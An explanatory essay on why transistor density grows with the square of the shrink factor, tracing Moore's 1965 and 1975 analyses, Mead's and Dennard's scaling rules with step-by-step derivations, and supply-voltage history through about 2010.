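# Quadratic gains from shrinking transistors and the rate of hardware progress

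## The geometry of a shrink and the claim built on it

A computer chip is a small, flat piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits, whose working parts are transistors. Manufacturers have been making transistors smaller since the 1960s. Because a chip is flat, shrinking its parts saves space in two dimensions, so halving the length and width of every part lets four times as many fit in the same area. This is the quadratic gain from shrinking. It explains how a modest yearly improvement in manufacturing precision could produce a much larger yearly increase in the number of parts on a chip. People who forecast computing, and more recently artificial intelligence, often build on this idea, though they do not always mean the same thing by it.

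### Switches on a flat surface

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage at one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. On and off represent one and zero, and everything a chip computes comes from combinations of these switches. The usual circuit for adding two binary digits and a carry uses 28 transistors. A chip the size of a fingernail holds billions, according to *The building blocks of technology* by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips.

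Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) describes how manufacturers use light to print billions of transistors, the switches on a chip. They coat a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, with a chemical that softens where light strikes it. They project a pattern onto the coating through a kind of stencil, the mask, then wash off the softened parts and etch the bare silicon underneath. The pattern on the mask is several times larger than the one the chip needs, so lenses or mirrors shrink it on the way to the wafer. A finished chip takes 100 or more of these patterns, one on top of another, by ASML's count. On a chip that computes, the transistors lie in one layer at the bottom and most of the patterns above them are wiring, so the number of transistors depends on the area available.

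The way chips are printed also gives chipmakers a reason to shrink transistors. Exposing a pattern with a billion transistors takes about as long as exposing one with a thousand. The work of making a chip depends mainly on the area printed, so fitting more transistors into the same area adds almost no cost, provided that the finer printing is not much more expensive.

The feature size is the smallest detail that the process can reliably produce, such as the width of one line. ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA* states the rule in its title. CD is the smallest feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the optics can collect, and k1 is a factor for the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. Halving the wavelength, with everything else unchanged, halves the width of the lines. The square appears only in the number of parts that fit on a surface. The smallest features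 on the most advanced chips measure a few dozen nanometres (billionths of a metre), while a red blood cell is 7,000 nanometres wide.

### Why density goes as the square

Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. Suppose that each transistor, together with its share of wiring and empty margin, takes up a rectangle of length x and width y. Then the density is

D = 1 / (x · y)

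Now divide every length in the design by the same number, κ (the Greek letter kappa), which engineers call the scaling factor. The rectangle measures x/κ by y/κ, and the new density is

D′ = 1 / ((x/κ) · (y/κ)) = κ² · D

With κ = 2, density quadruples. With κ = 1.4, it rises 1.96 times, which is usually rounded to a doubling. Each length falls to about 0.7 of what it was, so each transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The letter κ comes from Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Their example used κ = 5, shrinking a transistor's channel, the path that the current crosses, from 5 micrometres to 1, so 25 small transistors fit where one large one did. Steps between generations of chips have been far smaller, and the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4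 as the typical factor.

Gordon Moore, the engineer behind Moore's law, did the same calculation for the chips of his day. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) spaced components two thousandths of an inch apart, which gives 500 per inch and 250,000 per square inch. At that density, 65,000 components needed only about a quarter of a square inch. Halving the spacing to one thousandth of an inch would have given 1,000 per inch and a million per square inch.

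The chip industry later wrote the usual step into its definition of a node, or generation of manufacturing process. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), part of a joint plan by the world's chip makers, defined a new node as a reduction to about 0.7×, or 0.5× over two nodes. These figures refer to length, so the area of a transistor halves over one node and falls to a quarter over two. The 0.5 is easy to misread as an area, which understates the gain in density by a factor of two.

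All of this assumes that everything shrinks by the same factor. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, pointed out that line width and spacing matter equally. If lines 50 nanometres wide are separated by 50-nanometre gaps, the pattern repeats every 100 nanometres, a distance called the pitch. Halving the width of the lines but not the gaps reduces the pitch only to 75 nanometres. Density then rises by a factor of (100/75)², or about 1.78, rather than four, although the manufacturer could truthfully announce that it had halved its line width.

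### From a square to a pace

Squaring a number doubles its logarithm. So if lengths fall by a steady proportion each year, the logarithm of density rises exactly twice as fast as the logarithm of length falls.

Suppose that lengths fall to 1/√2, or about 0.707, of their previous value every two years, so that density doubles. Each year, lengths are then multiplied by the square root of 0.707, or 0.841, a fall of 15.9 percent. ITRS gives the same figure for a two-year cycle. Density is multiplied by √2, or 1.414, a rise of 41 percent. This is more than twice the percentage fall in length because percentages compound: when lengths fall by 15.9 percent, 18.9 percent more parts fit along a line, and 1.189 × 1.189 = 1.414. The factor of two is exact for the logarithms, which are about −0.173 for length and 0.347 for density.

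Density doubles in half the time it takes length to halve, so the two-year doubling people usually associate with Moore's law requires lengths to halve only every four years.

The industry has not always kept to two years. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, dates the change from a three-year cycle to a two-year cycle to the mid-1990s. A year's difference in the cycle looks small and makes a threefold difference to density within a decade:

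| | Lengths fall to 0.707 every two years | Lengths fall to 0.707 every three years |
|---|---|---|
| Length, change per year | −15.9% | −10.9% |
| Parts along a line, change per year | +18.9% | +12.2% |
| Density, change per year | +41.4% | +26.0% |
| Density after ten years | 32 times | 10 times |

Progress is exponential because transistors shrink by the same proportion every year, though people commonly make the mistake of crediting the square. Suppose engineers instead added a fixed amount of precision each year, equal to 18.9 percent of the starting level. After forty years, 8.6 times as many parts would fit along a line and 73 times as many on the whole surface. That growth is quadratic in time, and its annual rate would have fallen below 5 percent by then.

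Progress would still be exponential without the square. If transistors sat in single file along a thread and shrank by the same steady proportion, their count would rise by 18.9 percent a year and reach 1,024 times its starting value after forty years. With the square, the same shrink multiplies the count by 1,024², a little over a million. The square therefore doubles the exponent, but the growth is exponential only if the shrink is steady. That steadiness is an observation about engineers and their budgets. Moore found in 1975 that the gain in density from finer lines since 1959 fitted an exponential reasonably well, but the geometry does not guarantee that this will continue.

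### Three claims under one name

The quadratic growth described so far is in the number of transistors. Chip buyers care about how much computation they get for their money, and it is easy to confuse the two. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, about how AI might speed up its own development, Shulman cited a study of research productivity. It covered a period in which computing operations per second per dollar rose a million-fold while the labour behind them rose 18-fold. Patel recalled the study as reporting a 35 percent yearly rise in transistor density and a 7 percent yearly rise in researchers, and Shulman agreed that this was about right.

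The two versions are consistent. A million-fold rise takes 46 years at 35 percent a year, and an 18-fold rise takes 43 years at 7 percent. But they are consistent only because operations per dollar and transistors per area grew at roughly the same pace over that period, which the geometry alone does not imply.

"Quadratic benefits" can refer to three different quantities. One is the number of transistors per unit area, which grows with the square of the factor by which lengths shrink because the chip is flat. The only uncertainty is whether all the relevant lengths shrank.

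Another is computation per area. Twice the transistors do twice the work only if each switches as fast as before, designers can put all of them to use, and the chip can get rid of the heat. Under the rules that Dennard and colleagues worked out, voltages fall along with lengths, each transistor switches κ times faster, and the heat per unit of area stays constant. The same area then holds κ² times as many transistors and can perform κ³ rather than κ² times as many switching operations per second. According to Algorithmica's *Modern Hardware*, a 30 percent shrink under these rules doubles the density and lets the clock, which times the chip's operations, run 40 percent faster. Together these would multiply computation per area by 2.8. If the clock speed stays the same, the shrink at most doubles computation per area, unless the circuit design also improves.

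Computation per dollar also depends on the price of silicon. Flamm calculates the cost of a transistor by multiplying the cost of processing a unit of good silicon area by the area that one transistor occupies. A shrink by a factor of 0.7 halves the area but does not determine the processing cost. If that cost stays constant, transistors get 21 percent cheaper each year on a three-year cycle and almost 30 percent cheaper on a two-year cycle. If it doubled with every node, transistors would not get cheaper at all.

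It helps to measure all three quantities in the same way. Let G be the factor by which some quantity improved over a shrink with scaling factor κ. The effective exponent p is the power to which one must raise κ to get that gain:

G = κ^p, and so p = ln G / ln κ

For density, p is 2 when the geometry holds exactly. In the example where the lines shrank but the gaps did not, κ measured by line width is 2, but density rose by a factor of only 1.78, so p is 0.83. Computation per area has an exponent of 3 under the 1974 rules. The exponent for any quantity per dollar is its exponent per area minus the exponent of the cost per area. If κ is 1.414, density doubles and the cost per area rises by 20 percent, then the cost has an exponent of 0.53 and transistors per dollar have an exponent of 2 − 0.53 = 1.47.

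The exponent can also exceed 2 without any gain in speed. In 2003, ITRS planned for the half-pitch of DRAM, the main memory of a computer, to fall from 100 nanometres to 50 by 2009. It modelled the area of one memory cell as a·F², where F is the half-pitch and a is a number that depends on the cell's layout, and planned for a to fall from 8 to 6 over the same period. Halving F would quadruple the density, and the better layout would multiply it by a further 8/6. The total planned gain was therefore 5.3 times, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.4. These figures were targets rather than measurements, but they show how a gain from better design can be mistaken for a gain from shrinking.

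Small differences in p lead to large differences in growth. If lengths fall to 0.707 of their previous value every two years, then over a decade a quantity with an exponent of 1 grows by a factor of 5.7, one with an exponent of 2 by 32, and one with an exponent of 3 by 181. A forecaster who uses an exponent that is off by 1 will therefore be wrong by a factor of about 5.7 after a decade.

The exponent is less informative when κ is close to 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. A new process that shrinks lengths by 2 percent and raises density by 10 percent, mostly through redesign, has an exponent of nearly 5, which indicates little except that shrinking was not the main source of the gain. κ must also come from a length that can be measured on the chip, which rules out the labels of recent nodes, such as "3 nm".

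## 1965 to 1975: Moore's observation and Dennard's scaling rules

Moore's law started from five data points. In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes an internal paper in which he plotted the number of components (transistors, resistors and diodes) on a chip from 1959 to 1964. The number had roughly doubled every year. Moore drew a line through the points and extended it eleven years to 1975, where it reached 65,000 components.

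### Why Moore expected chips to grow

Moore plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, not the largest chip anyone could make. In a simple circuit, extra components add little to the total cost because they share one piece of silicon and one package. But more components also mean more ways for a chip to fail, and beyond some number the failures cost more than the sharing saves. In 1965 Moore put the lowest-cost number at about 50. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

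These figures were rough. Growth from 50 to 1,000 in five years is 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that doubling every year would give. Growth from 1,000 to 65,000 in the next five years is 65-fold, which is faster than doubling every year. The 65,000 makes most sense as sixteen doublings from the single transistor of 1959, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536.

Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed a public conversation in which Moore recalled that he wanted the article to convince people that putting more on each chip would make electronics cheap. At the time, people thought of integrated circuits as expensive parts that only the military could afford. The next chip on the way had about 60 components, so he doubled that every year for ten years and got about 60,000. "I never had any idea it was going to be at all precise," he said. The other speaker, Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute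 of Technology (Caltech), had coined the name "Moore's law".

In his article, Moore also addressed the objection that tens of thousands of components on one chip might overheat. He replied that a chip is flat, so every source of heat is close to a surface that can be cooled. He added that most of the power goes into charging the wires and other parts that store charge, and a smaller circuit has less to charge. He concluded that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. He gave no derivation and did not mention voltage, which the conclusion depends on.

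### Sixteen doublings, five of them from finer lines

The number of components did keep doubling about once a year. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, split the growth since 1959 into three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Finer lines and spaces had made room for about 32 times as many components per unit area. Together these give a factor of 640, but sixteen annual doublings come to about 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to better circuits and devices, which he called "cleverness".

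The factors multiply, so it is easier to compare them as doublings, which add:

| Cause of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16.0 |

Finer lines therefore supplied 5 of the 16 doublings. Lines narrowed from about 25 micrometres on the first integrated circuits of 1961 to 5 micrometres on the 1975 chip, which gives a factor of 5² = 25. Moore's figure of 32 is higher because he averaged the widths of lines and spaces, fitted an exponential to the results and calculated the gain from that curve over the full sixteen years.

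Cleverness mostly meant wasting less space. Early chips used much of their surface for wiring and for the barriers that electrically isolate neighbouring components. Designers reduced both and made the components themselves closer to the smallest size that the printing allowed.

Finer geometry raised density 32-fold, which implies that lengths shrank by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. With cleverness included, density rose about 3,300-fold, so it grew as the 4.7th power of the reduction in length, rather than the square expected from shrinking alone. For the number of components on a whole chip, the effective exponent was 6.4. Anyone who used this early record to estimate the effect of shrinking would have badly overestimated it.

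The factor for cleverness is the least certain of the three because Moore obtained it by dividing the total by the other two. It therefore absorbs any error in those factors and in the total, which came from the doubling rule rather than from a count of the components on the 1975 chip. If the true total had been half as large, cleverness would have contributed 5.7 of the 15 doublings, and finer lines would still have contributed only a third.

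Three years earlier, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) had given an account that appears to conflict with Moore's. In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, they printed a version of his plot and attributed most of the growth to the shrinking of individual devices. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions. If a designer redraws a transistor to take up less room at the same line width, the device has become smaller, but Moore would have counted the gain as cleverness.

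The distinction mattered for Moore's forecast because he thought the gains from cleverness were about to run out. The 1975 chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that passes packets of charge along a row of closely spaced electrodes. It needs no electrical contacts inside the array, so it has almost no space left to save. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had supplied 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore rounded this to a doubling every two years and expected the industry to reach that rate by the end of the decade.

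The CCD memories behind this reasoning failed as products because faint radioactivity in their packaging corrupted the stored data, as Moore told the audience in 2005. Hoeneisen and Mead had estimated that a CCD shift register, a simple kind of memory, took up about a quarter of the area of one made with ordinary transistors. That suggests that about two of Moore's 6.7 doublings from cleverness belonged to a design that the industry then dropped as a memory. His two-year figure survived even though part of his argument for it relied on that design.

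### Mead's cube

Smaller transistors can also switch faster, a benefit of finer lines that a count of components doesn't measure. Mead came to this through a question from Moore, for whom he consulted. Mead was studying tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets electrons leak through very thin insulators. Every transistor of the kind that later dominated the industry has an insulating layer under its gate, and Moore asked whether tunnelling would limit how small a transistor could be.

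Leakage through the insulator would eventually limit how far transistors could shrink, but not for a long time. Mead (2024), in *A Personal Journey Through the Information Revolution*, recalls that his group had made insulators 3 nanometres thick that leaked only a little. Those in transistors of the day were about 100 nanometres thick. That left room to shrink every length by a factor of about 30 and fit about 1,000 times as many transistors into the same area.

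Mead then worked out how the smaller transistors would behave and presented the result at a conference in 1968. Suppose engineers halve every length in a transistor and also halve the voltage. Four transistors now fit where one did. The electric field is the voltage divided by the distance, so it stays the same, and electrons cross the transistor at the same speed. They travel half as far, so the transistor switches twice as fast. Four times as many transistors, each twice as fast, can do eight times as much computation. In general, computation per area grows with the cube of the scaling factor.

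Many in the audience expected such a chip to melt. Mead answered that power per unit area does not change if the voltage falls along with the lengths. Computation per watt therefore also grows with the cube, and The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* reports the result in this form.

The dates in this story come from people's memories. The Technium puts Moore's question in 1967, while Mead puts it in about 1968. Mead also remembers Robert Dennard of IBM giving a talk that confirmed the result a year later, but Dennard's manager dates the start of IBM's work to 1970 and its first formal presentation to December 1972. The general idea was older. The Computer History Museum's *1974* cites a 1962 report in which Thomas Stanley of the electronics company RCA pointed out that shrinking particularly suits the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor, which has an insulated gate. The length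 that limits its speed lies flat on the chip, so finer printing can shorten it directly, whereas the corresponding length in the older bipolar transistor runs vertically into the silicon.

### The limits that Hoeneisen and Mead calculated

In 1972 Mead and his student Bruce Hoeneisen published a calculation of how small an MOS transistor could get. Manufacturers dope the silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts. The transistor's two ends, the source and the drain, are each surrounded by a depletion region, a zone that has lost its mobile charges. In a transistor that is too small, the two regions meet and current flows regardless of the gate voltage, so the transistor no longer works as a switch.

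A shorter channel therefore needs thinner depletion regions. Lower voltage or heavier doping makes them thinner. But with heavier doping, the gate needs a stronger electric field to turn the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the insulator. Hoeneisen and Mead found that this trade-off sets the minimum size.

For a supply of 2 volts, they calculated a minimum channel length of about 0.4 micrometres, a tenth of the shortest in use at the time. About 30 million such transistors would fit on a square centimetre. The lowest workable supply for a transistor of minimum size was 0.7 volts, with a channel of 0.15 micrometres and an insulator 5 nanometres thick. In *Q&A*, Mead told Courtland that he and Hoeneisen had arrived at a size of 150 nanometres, which presumably refers to this channel length. He remembered it as about a hundred times smaller than anyone had thought possible.

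Hoeneisen and Mead expected chips to reach the limit within a decade if the number of devices kept doubling every year. They specified that the limit applied to flat silicon transistors with silicon dioxide insulators, "as we know them today". By 2006, manufacturers had shrunk dimensions below 100 nanometres, according to the Computer History Museum. Hoeneisen and Mead had therefore underestimated how small transistors could get and greatly underestimated how long the shrinking could continue, although they were far more optimistic than most engineers in 1972.

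### Dennard's rules, line by line

IBM arrived at the same idea while trying to solve a practical problem. In 1970 its researchers wanted a memory chip that could replace the fastest magnetic disks, at about a thousandth of the cost of main memory at the time. Critchlow, who managed the group, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that this required shrinking the existing technology fivefold. He and Dennard chose to scale down a transistor they already understood instead of designing a new one. Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen worked out the scaling rules within a few days.

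The group faced the obstacle that Hoeneisen and Mead analysed. Dennard (1981) wrote that when the source and drain were less than about 4 micrometres apart, the gate voltage needed to switch the transistor dropped sharply, because the depletion regions had begun to merge. The group looked for a way to shrink these regions in proportion to everything else.

The solution that Dennard and colleagues published in 1974 changes three things at once. It divides every length by κ, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the insulator. It divides every voltage by κ. It multiplies the concentration of doping by κ. Write L and W for the length and width of the channel, t for the thickness of the insulator, V for voltage and N for doping, and mark the new values with a prime:

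L′ = L/κ, W′ = W/κ, t′ = t/κ, V′ = V/κ, N′ = κN

**Electric field.** The field is voltage divided by distance. Both fall by κ, so the field stays the same:

V′/L′ = (V/κ) / (L/κ) = V/L

Charges therefore move at the same speed as before, and the insulator is under no more strain.

**Depletion regions.** The width w of a depletion region depends on the square root of voltage over doping. With ε for the permittivity of silicon (a measure of how it responds to an electric field) and q for the charge of an electron:

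w = √(2εV / qN)

w′ = √(2ε(V/κ) / (qκN)) = w/κ

The lower voltage and the heavier doping each shrink the region by a factor of √κ, so together they shrink it by κ, the same factor as the channel. If the voltage and doping stayed the same, w would not change, and the two regions would soon meet as the channel shrank.

This step is slightly idealised, because a silicon junction has a small built-in voltage that does not fall with the supply voltage. Dennard and colleagues compensated by adjusting a separate voltage applied to the silicon underneath the transistor.

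**Capacitance.** Capacitance measures how much charge a part stores for each volt across it. It is proportional to area and inversely proportional to the thickness of the insulator. If A is the area:

C = εA/t

C′ = ε(A/κ²) / (t/κ) = C/κ

Here ε refers to the insulator instead of the silicon. The smaller area reduces the capacitance by a factor of κ², but the thinner insulator increases it by a factor of κ.

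**Current.** The current through a transistor that is switched on is

I = (με/t) · (W/L) · (Vg − Vt − Vd/2) · Vd

where μ describes how easily charges move through the silicon, Vg is the gate voltage, Vd is the voltage between source and drain, and Vt is the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. The first factor rises by κ because t is smaller. W/L does not change. The last two factors are both voltages, and each falls by κ. So

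I′ = κ · 1 · (1/κ) · (1/κ) · I = I/κ

This works only if the threshold falls along with the other voltages. Voltage divided by current, which is the transistor's resistance, stays the same.

**Delay.** To switch, a circuit has to move a charge of CV with a current of I. The time this takes is

τ = CV/I

τ′ = (C/κ)(V/κ) / (I/κ) = τ/κ

This agrees with Mead's picture of electrons that cover a shorter distance at the same speed.

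**Power per circuit.** Power is voltage times current:

P′ = (V/κ)(I/κ) = P/κ²

**Energy per switch.** Energy is power multiplied by time:

E′ = (P/κ²)(τ/κ) = E/κ³

The energy needed to charge a capacitance, which is proportional to CV², gives the same result because C contributes one factor of κ and V² contributes two.

**Power density.** The area of each circuit falls by κ², just as its power does:

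P′/A′ = (P/κ²) / (A/κ²) = P/A

Density rises by κ² and switching speed by κ, so computation per unit area rises by κ³. Each operation uses 1/κ³ as much energy, so the heat per unit area does not change.

### A shrink of 1.4 and a shrink of 5

The table shows the rules applied to the typical step between generations and to the step IBM wanted to take. Each figure is a multiple of the value before the shrink.

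| Quantity | Rule | κ = 1.4 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths and voltages | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Doping | κ | 1.4 | 5 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Current | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Delay | 1/κ | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Circuits per area | κ² | 1.96 | 25 |
| Power density | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switching operations per second per area | κ³ | 2.74 | 125 |

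An imaginary chip of one square centimetre has a million circuits. Each circuit switches 100 million times a second and uses 10 microwatts, so the chip uses 10 watts. After a shrink with κ = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds 1.96 million circuits. Each switches 140 million times a second and uses 5.1 microwatts, so the chip still uses 10 watts. With κ = 5 instead, the chip holds 25 million circuits that each switch 500 million times a second and use 0.4 microwatts. It also uses 10 watts, but performs 125 times as many switching operations per second as the original chip.

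Lowering the voltage is the easiest of Dennard's scaling rules to leave out. If engineers shrink the lengths by a factor of κ but keep the voltage the same, the current rises by κ according to the current formula, so each circuit uses κ times as much power in 1/κ² of the area. Power density therefore rises by κ³. For κ = 5 that is a factor of 125, and Mead's chip would have melted, as people told him it would.

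Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues on these grounds that Dennard scaling was necessary, though not sufficient, for Moore's law to continue for decades. This holds over the very long run, since chips that get hotter with every generation must eventually fail. But "necessary" is too strong for any particular decade, because chips that start out cool can get hotter for years before heat becomes the limit, and designers can also use circuits that waste less power.

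Keeping power density constant as transistors shrink is useful only if the density was tolerable to begin with, and the type of circuit can matter more than the shrink. Hoeneisen and Mead calculated the heat from tightly packed inverters, the simplest logic circuits, at the smallest size that 2 volts allowed. Inverters that drew power only when they switched would produce 0.71 watts per square centimetre at 10 million cycles a second. Inverters of a common type that drew a steady current half of the time would produce 2,000 watts per square centimetre.

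Their figures come from a separate calculation, so they also provide a check on Dennard's rules. For the inverters that drew power only when switching, they compared supplies of 4 volts and 2 volts at the same clock speed. At the lower voltage, the minimum channel length fell from 0.72 to 0.41 micrometres, and the power density fell from 1.5 to 0.71 watts per square centimetre. Under Dennard's rules, halving both lengths and voltages should halve the power density at a fixed clock speed, and doubling the clock speed should restore it. Here, doubling the clock speed would give 1.42 watts per square centimetre, close to the original 1.5. The match is not exact, partly because the minimum length fell by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

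Finer lines supplied 5 of the 16 doublings in the number of components over the period that Moore analysed. Larger chips also added components, but did not make them faster. If transistors had followed the 1974 rules throughout, the 5.7-fold shrink in line width would also have made each one 5.7 times faster. Computation per area would then have grown with the cube of the shrink, gaining 7.5 doublings from finer lines alone, or one every 2.1 years, compared with one every 3.2 years for the density due to finer lines.

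Critchlow notes that a chip with more circuits tends to need more space for the wires between them, which reduces the gains in density, speed and power. He adds that in practice the efficiencies of putting more functions on one chip outweighed this loss, and that manufacturers could add more layers of wiring.

### The test devices

Dennard and colleagues made transistors to test the rules. The gate insulator was 100 nanometres thick in the larger ones and 20 nanometres thick in the smaller ones, so κ was 5. When they multiplied the smaller device's currents and voltages by five, its current-voltage curves nearly matched those of the larger device. The threshold voltage also fell by a factor of five, as predicted.

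The paper acknowledges that the agreement in current was partly luck, because the exact channel lengths were uncertain. More accurate measurements on larger devices showed that charges moved about 10 percent less easily in the more heavily doped silicon, a small departure from the scaling rules, which assume no change.

Dennard first presented the work in December 1972. He later recalled hearing laughter when he said that the device needed an insulator 20 nanometres thick, because many people thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical limit. Mead's group had already measured insulators 3 nanometres thick, but measuring a thin film in a laboratory is much easier than producing one reliably on every transistor of a chip.

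The transistor that Dennard and colleagues recommended did not follow the scaling rules exactly. They used ion implantation, which fires doping atoms into the silicon with a controlled energy, to place the doping more precisely. This let them use an insulator 35 nanometres thick, which was easier to make than one of 20. It also meant a supply of 4 volts instead of 3 and a threshold of 0.9 volts instead of 0.4. The current was about 20 percent lower than in the strictly scaled device, but the capacitance was only about half as large, and they estimated that speed and power would be about the same. So engineers treated the rules as a guide from the beginning and deviated from them when that made manufacturing easier.

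A single transistor is also a much easier test than a working chip. In 1975 the IBM group took the design of an existing memory chip that stored about 8,000 bits and shrank its features from 3.75 micrometres to 1.25, a κ of 3. The usual chemical etching could make isolated transistors that small but could not make them packed closely together, so the group had to develop a dry etching process that cut straight down instead of sideways. Critchlow writes that the finished chip had a major impact on IBM and on many people in the industry.

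The Computer History Museum says that the 1974 paper, more than either of the 1972 ones, caught the industry's attention, and that it gave Moore's law a scientific foundation. It did so only in a limited sense. The rules explained why smaller transistors would be worth making and why they would not overheat, but they did not determine how fast transistors would shrink. Mead has always described that pace as a matter of human belief, in that people put in the effort because they expect it to succeed.

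### Wires and switching off

Moore later said that making things smaller improved everything at once, with little need for trade-offs. Dennard and colleagues had identified two exceptions in 1974.

Wires were one of them. The resistance of a wire is proportional to its length divided by its cross-section. If every dimension shrinks by κ, the length falls by κ but the cross-section falls by κ², so the resistance rises by κ. The capacitance of the wire falls by κ. The time a signal needs to travel along it depends on resistance times capacitance, so it does not change:

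R′C′ = (κR)(C/κ) = RC

Meanwhile, the transistors at either end of the wire have become κ times faster. After a shrink with κ = 5, a wire that once added a tenth as much delay as a transistor now adds half as much.

This calculation assumes that the wire gets shorter. A wire that must still cross a chip of the original size keeps its length while its cross-section shrinks by a factor of κ², so its resistance rises by the same factor. Its capacitance stays about the same, because the wire is narrower but the insulation around it is thinner. The delay therefore rises by a factor of κ², which for κ = 5 is 25-fold, or 125-fold relative to the switching time of the faster transistors. Dennard and colleagues warned that long lines would make it hard to benefit from the higher switching speed.

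Thin wires cause problems for the power supply too. The current falls by a factor of κ but the wire's cross-section falls by κ², so each unit of cross-section carries κ times as much current. Hoeneisen and Mead explain that a dense current gradually moves the metal's atoms along the wire, until it becomes thin in places and burns out. The voltage lost along a supply line stays the same, but the supply voltage falls by a factor of κ, so the loss is κ times larger as a share of the supply.

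Dennard and colleagues considered these problems minor for the chips of their day but significant at widths of about a micrometre. They suggested wider power lines and better conductors for signals. According to Critchlow, manufacturers in the following decades kept wires thicker than the scaling rules prescribed and added layers of wide, thick wiring on top. In the late 1990s they also began to use copper, which has a lower resistance.

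The other exception was the voltage needed to turn a transistor off. A transistor still conducts below its threshold voltage, but the current falls exponentially as the gate voltage falls. Dividing the lengths and voltages by κ does not change the steepness of that fall, which depends mainly on temperature.

For illustration, suppose that the current drops by a factor of ten for every 0.1 volts below the threshold. In the larger test device, which has a threshold of 2 volts, a gate at zero volts is twenty steps below the threshold, and the remaining current is negligible. In the strictly scaled device, which has a threshold of 0.4 volts, it is only four steps below, so the transistor still passes a ten-thousandth of its threshold current when it is off. One more shrink with κ = 1.4 lowers the threshold to 0.29 volts and raises that fraction about 14-fold.

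Dividing the temperature by κ as well would restore the scaling. For κ = 5, a chip designed for room temperature would have to run at about −213 °C. Dennard and colleagues rejected this because charges move much more easily through cold silicon, which would upset the rule for current. IBM's researchers later investigated chips cooled with liquid nitrogen, partly because transistors switch off more sharply in the cold. For chips at room temperature or above, Dennard and colleagues concluded in 1974 that designers would have to accept the leakage. The leakage was a particular concern for the memory chips the group was trying to build, because they store each bit as a small charge that drains away through a transistor that is supposed to be off.

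## 1975 to 2012: voltage follows the shrink, then stops

For about fifteen years after Dennard and colleagues published their rules, chipmakers kept shrinking transistors but did not lower the voltage. Early MOS chips ran on 10 to 20 volts, according to Critchlow. The common logic chips of the time, a bipolar family known as TTL, ran on 5 volts, and customers wanted MOS chips that worked with them. By the mid-1970s 5 volts had become the standard for MOS chips too, and it remained so until about 1990.

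### Fifteen years at 5 volts

At first, 5 volts was less than the transistors could withstand, and many chips of the late 1970s would have been faster at a higher voltage. But each time transistors shrank while the voltage stayed at 5 volts, the electric field inside them grew stronger.

On paper this looks like a good trade. If the voltage V stays fixed while lengths shrink by κ, the current I rises by κ and the capacitance C falls by κ. The delay τ is then

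τ′ = (C/κ)V / (κI) = τ/κ²

At a fixed voltage, circuits would speed up by κ² instead of the κ that Dennard's rules predict, although power density would rise by κ³. In practice, chipmakers did not get most of the extra speed, because charges in silicon stop speeding up once the field is strong enough, an effect called velocity saturation. When saturation is complete, a shrink leaves the current unchanged, so the delay falls only by κ and power density rises by κ². Chipmakers were therefore getting roughly the speedup that Dennard's rules predict, but their chips produced more heat per unit area.

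They could do this for a while because they changed the type of circuit. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), early chips drew power whether or not they were computing anything, and by the early 1980s one Hewlett-Packard processor gave off more than 7 watts, which was very high at the time. By the mid-1980s most processor designers had moved to CMOS, which pairs two opposite kinds of transistor so that one is always off and the circuit draws almost no power unless its output changes. Moving to CMOS cut the power for a given computation more than 30-fold. Shrinking from 2 micrometres to 0.5 at a fixed voltage multiplies power density by about 16, so in principle the saving from CMOS could offset the increase over that whole period.

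Besides heat, another problem was that some electrons in a strong field gain enough energy to damage the transistor. Critchlow writes that these "hot" electrons kept the channels of 5-volt transistors from getting shorter than 1 to 1.5 micrometres, until a redesigned transistor allowed about 0.6. Engineers had been discussing a move to 3.3 volts since the mid-1980s, but the people who sold and built systems resisted because they had invested heavily in 5-volt parts. Heat and reliability problems forced the change around 1990.

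### Falling voltage and faster clocks

For the next decade and a half, the supply voltage fell by a factor of about 1.5 every few years. The later figures below come from an industry roadmap reproduced in Kogge (2018), *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*. Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, and the last column shows how much energy the lower voltage saved, excluding any saving from smaller capacitance.

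| Date | Supply voltage | Switching energy due to voltage (5 V = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s to about 1990 | 5 V | 1 |
| Early 1990s | 3.3 V | 0.44 |
| 1996 | 2.5 V | 0.25 |
| 2000 | 1.8 V | 0.13 |
| 2005 | 1.1 V | 0.05 |
| 2010 | 1.0 V | 0.04 |

Lower voltage made switching about 20 times more efficient between 1990 and 2005, but only 1.2 times more efficient over the next five years.

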